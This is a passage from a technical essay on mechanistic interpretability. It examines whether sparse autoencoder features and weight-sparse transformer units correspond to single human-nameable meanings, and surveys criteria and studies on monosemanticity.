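Only about 1% of sememes had a nearly complete match with a single direction, but a direction that matches a sememe poorly can still be easy to name. In Gemma 2 2B, on average, 69% of the entries that activated a sememe's best-matching direction belonged to that sememe, but they covered only 23% of its entries. For example, a direction for districts of Beijing would match "district" poorly because it would cover only some of that sememe's entries.

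The scores for combinations are less informative than they look, because the search could choose from millions of directions and kept adding whichever one most improved F1 on the same list of entries. It considered any direction for which at least half the activating entries belonged to the sememe, even if only two entries activated it. Adding a direction raises F1 whenever the share of correct entries among the new ones exceeds half the current F1, so if half of the new entries are correct, F1 rises unless it is already 1.

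With enough small directions to choose from, the search could assemble a fairly good match for almost any list. If it found every correct entry and an equal number of wrong ones, F1 would be 0.67. The combinations for "morning" in Gemma 2 2B included "bagel", which is understandable, but also "cryptanalysis", which has no obvious connection. Hu and colleagues found that combinations spread over more layers did not score higher, but this doesn't rule out the problem. Running the same search on random lists of entries would show how much of the improvement comes from the search itself.

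Two studies from 2025 compared human and network concepts without a prepared list of concepts. Both used a task in which the participant sees three objects and picks the odd one out. Researchers can use many such choices to estimate a small set of dimensions that would explain them.

- Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, derived the choices of an image classifier from its activations. Its dimensions mostly reflected visual properties, while people's mostly reflected meaning.
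- Du and colleagues, in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million choices from language models, some of which could also process images. The 66 resulting dimensions were easy to interpret and grouped objects much as people do.

These results are compatible because the networks were trained differently and only the first study looked inside one. Both studies also used everyday objects that people have words for, which makes it harder to find a dimension that people lack. Mahner and colleagues also warn about labels, because the classifier's dimensions looked consistent and interpretable on their own but differed substantially from human ones when the two were compared directly.

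### Why labelled features look human

Labelling methods tend to exaggerate the share of features that correspond to human concepts. Typically, a language model describes each feature in ordinary words, and researchers then study the features whose descriptions seem good. Suppose that 4,000 of 10,000 features correspond to human concepts. If the model produces a convincing description for 90% of these and for 20% of the others, researchers keep 3,600 + 1,200 = 4,800 features. All of these have a human label, but only 75% correspond to human concepts, compared with 40% of the original set.

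The dictionary may also be a selective sample. Ronge and colleagues note that the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, which Anthropic considered orders of magnitude short of a complete set. Nobody has defined a complete set, so we can't tell whether the missing features resemble the ones found.

Sampling features at random and reporting the failures helps. Hu and colleagues did this when they scored features for monosemanticity. They took ten random features from each SAE and up to ten random examples that activated each one, then calculated the share of examples that fit a single meaning. For image models, however, they did not count shared colours or simple textures unless these had a recognisable meaning. A feature that consistently detected an unnamed texture would therefore score badly, but it would be a mistake to count it as polysemantic.

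### What SAEs leave out

Some unnamed structure may be missing from an SAE's dictionary. The two published Gemma Scope SAEs that Hu and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 2B reconstructed 72% and 76% of the variation in the model's activations on Wikipedia text, averaged over six layers. The variation they missed could include features that no one has had a chance to label.

The SAE could also be at fault. In the triangle example, when A and B are both active, the simple ReLU readout produces a reconstruction only half as long as the real activation vector, even though the dictionary contains every feature.

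Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) examined this remainder in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that a linear function of the original activation vector could predict about half of the error, as we would expect if part of the error consisted of ordinary directions that the dictionary lacks. The unpredictable half seemed to contain fewer such directions, and SAEs trained on it worked less well. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the unpredictable half still accounted for a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions.

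Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. A better method of computing the sparse code reduced the unpredictable error only very slightly, so the simple encoder is less likely to be the main cause. The network might use curved or other non-linear structures that no list of directions describes well, but Engels and colleagues did not identify any specific feature in the remainder that people could not name.

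### Coining new words

If a network has useful concepts that we lack words for, we could invent the words, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that a new word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey something precise. They add each new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the vector that represents it. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

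In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain what their new words meant. One model described a word trained on incorrect answers as meaning an incomplete, incoherent or meaningless answer. The researchers checked such explanations by putting them in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved similarly. Some explanations included words that people would see as unrelated to the new word's meaning, but that had much the same effect on the model as the new word.

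The method clearly works for controlling the model, but these experiments mainly taught it new words for length, variety and incorrectness, which are human concepts that already have names. A stronger test would start with an unlabelled direction that the network uses, attach a word to it, and measure whether people can learn to predict when the word applies.

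## Whether monosemanticity is a coherent target

Researchers want units with one meaning because they hope to understand a whole network by understanding its parts. This hope depends on four claims:

- An explanation of a network has to divide it into parts.
- If each part has one meaning, people can combine those meanings into an account of the whole.
- Networks contain such parts.
- Current methods can find them.

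### From parts to the whole

Explaining a network with billions of weights requires dividing it into parts, but those parts needn't be neurons or single directions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of part as a hypothesis. They cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features varied between separately trained SAEs but subspaces were reproducible. If that holds generally, the real part may be a group of directions, and the single directions within it may be an arbitrary way of dividing it.

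Knowing what each part means doesn't tell us how the parts work together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in both halves of one motor region predicts the movement. Each half might work alone, support the other or depend on it. Hu and colleagues describe how Li and colleagues (2016) distinguished between these possibilities. When they briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the animal had to move. So either half could maintain the plan and restore the other. We couldn't infer this from the label "upcoming movement", which fits both halves equally well.

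Monosemantic units could still be a useful first step, though they aren't strictly necessary. For example, three Pythia neurons each respond to many phrases, including "social security", but the sum of their activations identifies "social security" almost perfectly.

The claim that networks contain parts with one meaning is harder to defend. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls a version of it the "monosemanticity assumption", which is roughly that every variable a network represents has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. The post acknowledges that this is hard to state precisely, and it could also be false. In a written number, the digit 2 stands for two, twenty or two hundred depending on its position, and a network could use its units in the same way. The curve detectors are good evidence that some units have their own meaning, but the assumption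 covers all of them.

Even if such parts exist, SAEs may not find them. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) argues that SAEs that reconstruct activations accurately from few features are often not monosemantic. The coloured shapes show how this can happen, since an SAE can represent a blue square with one active entry for "blue square" instead of two for "blue" and "square". *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) also found that SAEs isolate features incompletely.

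Chen et al. (2026) give a more hopeful result in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They prove that their training algorithm recovers all the monosemantic features if the data come from a particular statistical model, and they report that a practical variant beat other methods on language models with up to 2 billion parameters. But the proof assumes that monosemantic features produced the data, so it isn't evidence that real networks have them.

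### Five criteria that come apart

All but the first of the four claims rely on the idea of a single meaning. According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, researchers use at least five criteria for it:

- **Coherent inputs:** the unit fires on inputs that belong together.
- **Reliable detection:** it tracks a particular concept.
- **Short description:** a brief phrase captures its behaviour.
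- **Single causal role:** it does one job in the network's computation.
- **No further split:** it can't be divided into smaller components.

An explanation can predict a unit's activations well without describing the unit's effects on the output. Suppose a unit is 0 on everything except numbers, where it is 1 on an ordinary number, 2 on a number in brackets, 3 on a price and 4 on a price in brackets. Later layers raise the probability of a closing bracket when the value is 2 or 4, and of the word "million" when it is 3 or 4. If each of the four cases makes up 1% of tokens, the explanation "numbers" has a correlation of 0.91 with the unit's activations. That score is excellent by the usual standards, but the explanation leaves out brackets and prices, which determine the unit's two effects.

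A second unit has the opposite problem. Its value is 1 when the answer to an addition is even, whether the question is about plain numbers, weekdays or months, and later layers use it only to tell whether the answer is even. Llama-3.1-8B has features somewhat like this. The unit detects even sums perfectly, but if the three kinds of question are equally common and half of the answers in each are even, it is a poor detector of questions about months, with an F1 of 0.4.

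| Criterion | Number unit | Even-sum unit |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent inputs | Yes | Apparently not, since the subjects differ |
| Reliable detection | Yes, of numbers | Yes, but only of even sums |
| Short description | Yes | Yes, once someone thinks of it |
| Single causal role | No | Yes |
| No further split | No, if we want to predict the next token | Yes |

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that only two conditions define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the network's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria are either inconclusive evidence or properties that make a unit easier for people to understand.

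The two example units support this view. The number unit has coherent inputs and detects numbers reliably, but it still mixes two variables. A short description is helpful, but whether one exists depends partly on our vocabulary, and adding a word to English shouldn't reduce the number of meanings a unit has.

Neither defining condition is enough by itself, either. Without the condition about splitting, we could treat the number unit's value as one variable with five possible values, and bundle any other pair of variables in the same way. The condition rules this out because "in brackets" and "is a price" give two simple, independent rules in place of a list of cases. But a unit that has no effect on the network would also meet this condition, since no split can improve the explanation of its effect.

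This definition is hard to meet. Joshi and colleagues point out that predicting when a feature activates doesn't confirm its causal role, and that an ablation supports claims only about the prompts tested. For the even-sum unit, we would need to switch its value on many questions across different subjects and check that the answers change as they would if the model had the parity wrong. Most evidence for monosemantic units is about their inputs, so by this definition it is suggestive at best.

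### How finely to divide meanings

The phrase "at the chosen level of detail" carries much of the weight in this definition. Suppose a unit has the value 1 for every dog. It has one meaning if our list of features contains "dog", but several if the list contains breeds. Jermyn and colleagues, who trained toy networks to be monosemantic, used a score that makes this dependence exact:

r = strongest response to any feature / sum of the positive responses to all features

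One test for monosemanticity in toy networks measures a neuron's response to one feature at a time. It divides the largest response by the sum of all the responses, and counts the neuron as monosemantic if this ratio, r, is above 0.999. The result depends on how the features are listed. For a neuron that responds equally to four breeds of dog, r is 1 if the list has a single entry for "dog", but 0.25 if it has an entry for each breed instead. In a toy network, the researchers choose the list. Zhang and Wang accept that nobody has a complete list for a real language model, and that testing whether a neuron has a single meaning requires a set of concepts at a stated level of detail.

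This makes monosemanticity relative but not incoherent. A pack of cards is one pack and also 52 cards, so "how many are there?" has a definite answer once we say what we are counting. Similarly, "this unit has one meaning" is incomplete until we say what we want to explain and how precisely.

If someone can choose the level of detail after seeing the unit, any neuron can be called monosemantic, because even "cat or car" is a single category if the categories are coarse enough. The network's computation limits this choice. A unit with the same value for every breed passes on no information about breed, so dividing its meaning by breed can't improve an explanation of its effects. Similarly, separating "cat" from "car" can't improve the explanation if later layers always process the two in the same way.

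The available data also limit the choice. Joshi and colleagues describe a kind of SAE that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some respects. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method can't separate them. A unit may therefore seem indivisible only because the data lack examples in which its parts vary separately.

There may be no right number of meanings for a continuous quantity. InceptionV1's ten curve detectors cover different orientations, but the number ten is arbitrary, and a larger dictionary could always add an entry between two others. It makes more sense to treat orientation as one variable with a range of values. The range has a natural division only if a later part of the network divides it, for example with a threshold.

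### Training networks to have simpler parts

Researchers can also try to train a network to have monosemantic units, instead of looking for them in a finished network. Softmax linear units were an early attempt. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained the weights instead. They trained language models on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages spreading a concept over many coordinates.

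The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 when they fixed everything else at its average value. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

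The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. The second unit represents one variable with two values, but someone who examined its positive and negative examples separately would think they had two different meanings.

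A circuit for nested lists shows how a continuous value can acquire a natural division. One unit detects opening brackets, an attention head averages its value over all preceding tokens, and a second head applies a threshold to decide whether to close one list or two. Gao and colleagues call the averaged value "nesting depth", but this is only approximately right. "Opening brackets per token" is a less natural description, but it predicts an error the model makes. A flat list with one bracket in ten tokens averages 0.1, while a nested list with two brackets in 40 tokens averages 0.05, so the nested list looks shallower. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did, as did dense models with similar abilities.

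These explanations are unusually complete, but Gao and colleagues report that even here only some units have exactly one meaning over the whole training distribution. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only nine. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several units that also do other things, though much less than in dense models.

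Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models with comparable abilities. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao considers the need for special training a drawback, but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean. Larger models improve the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult.

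Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models alongside dense ones and learned maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark unit in the sparse model and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. These results are preliminary, but they offer a possible way to apply the method to ordinary models.

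A small circuit may also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't match what the model computes. This objection is serious because a small set of units might perform a task in isolation even if the whole model performs it differently. Gao and colleagues say that replacing units with their averages is an imperfect test.

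Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights, so they didn't have to choose tasks. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. For example, if removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010, restoring it where a good rule applies might reduce the increase to 0.001, while restoring it elsewhere might reduce it only to 0.009. A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the increase and restoring it elsewhere undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text.

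| Model | Non-zero weights with a rule that passes on the original text | Passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The difference between sparse and dense models is convincing, and it grows under the stricter test. The percentages are less certain. They vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, and the abstract gives a higher range, 12 to 31%, than the strictest test supports. The rules describe when a weight matters but don't explain what it does. They also cover only nearby tokens, so they may miss weights with more abstract functions.

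One neuron in the first of these models fires mainly on numbers, so "detects digits" seems a reasonable description. But its nine non-zero input weights correspond to separate rules, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The neuron can accurately be said to have one meaning when explaining what it responds to overall, and several when explaining how it recognises each kind of number.

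Another approach, which seems less demanding than making the weights sparse, is to keep only the strongest MLP activations on each token. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an automatic interpretability score of 0.866 for neurons in such a model, and finds that moderately wider layers can make up for the performance lost to extreme sparsity. However, the number unit above would also do well on this kind of score.

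Researchers can specially train networks so that more units have a single role, if they accept the tradeoffs, but this doesn't show that ordinary networks already contain such units in some hidden form.

### Judging units by their usefulness

Some researchers think the search for units with one meaning is the wrong priority. Joshi and colleagues describe a shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", which means working towards measurable goals instead of trying to explain the model's internals. On this view, a good unit helps us predict or change what a model does, and a polysemantic unit is preferable to a monosemantic one if it does this better.

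SAEs have a mixed record by this standard. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes built on SAE features did, especially for kinds of request absent from the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. The AxBench paper found that even simple baselines beat SAEs at steering language models. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a web page at Stanford, recounts a later argument, made in response, that SAEs can beat those baselines.

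These comparisons fairly test whether SAEs are the best tool for detecting or controlling a *known* concept. But SAEs can also find concepts that nobody was looking for, which a benchmark of known concepts doesn't measure. The results are also weak evidence about whether monosemantic units would be useful, since SAE features often aren't monosemantic.

Joshi and colleagues object more broadly that success on a measurable goal doesn't tell us when it will carry over to new situations. For example, a circuit that explains a behaviour on one set of prompts can fail on another. Similarly, if changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests in our tests, the change may still fail against a new way of tricking the model. To predict whether it will, we need to know what those activations do in the computation.

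The pragmatic view resolves the problem of how finely to divide meanings, because the task determines which distinctions matter. A content filter might need only one unit for "weapons", while a tool for investigating illegal arms sales might need separate ones for rifles and missiles. But units chosen for one task may be useless for another, and we don't yet know which distinctions we would need to anticipate failures that nobody has thought to test for.
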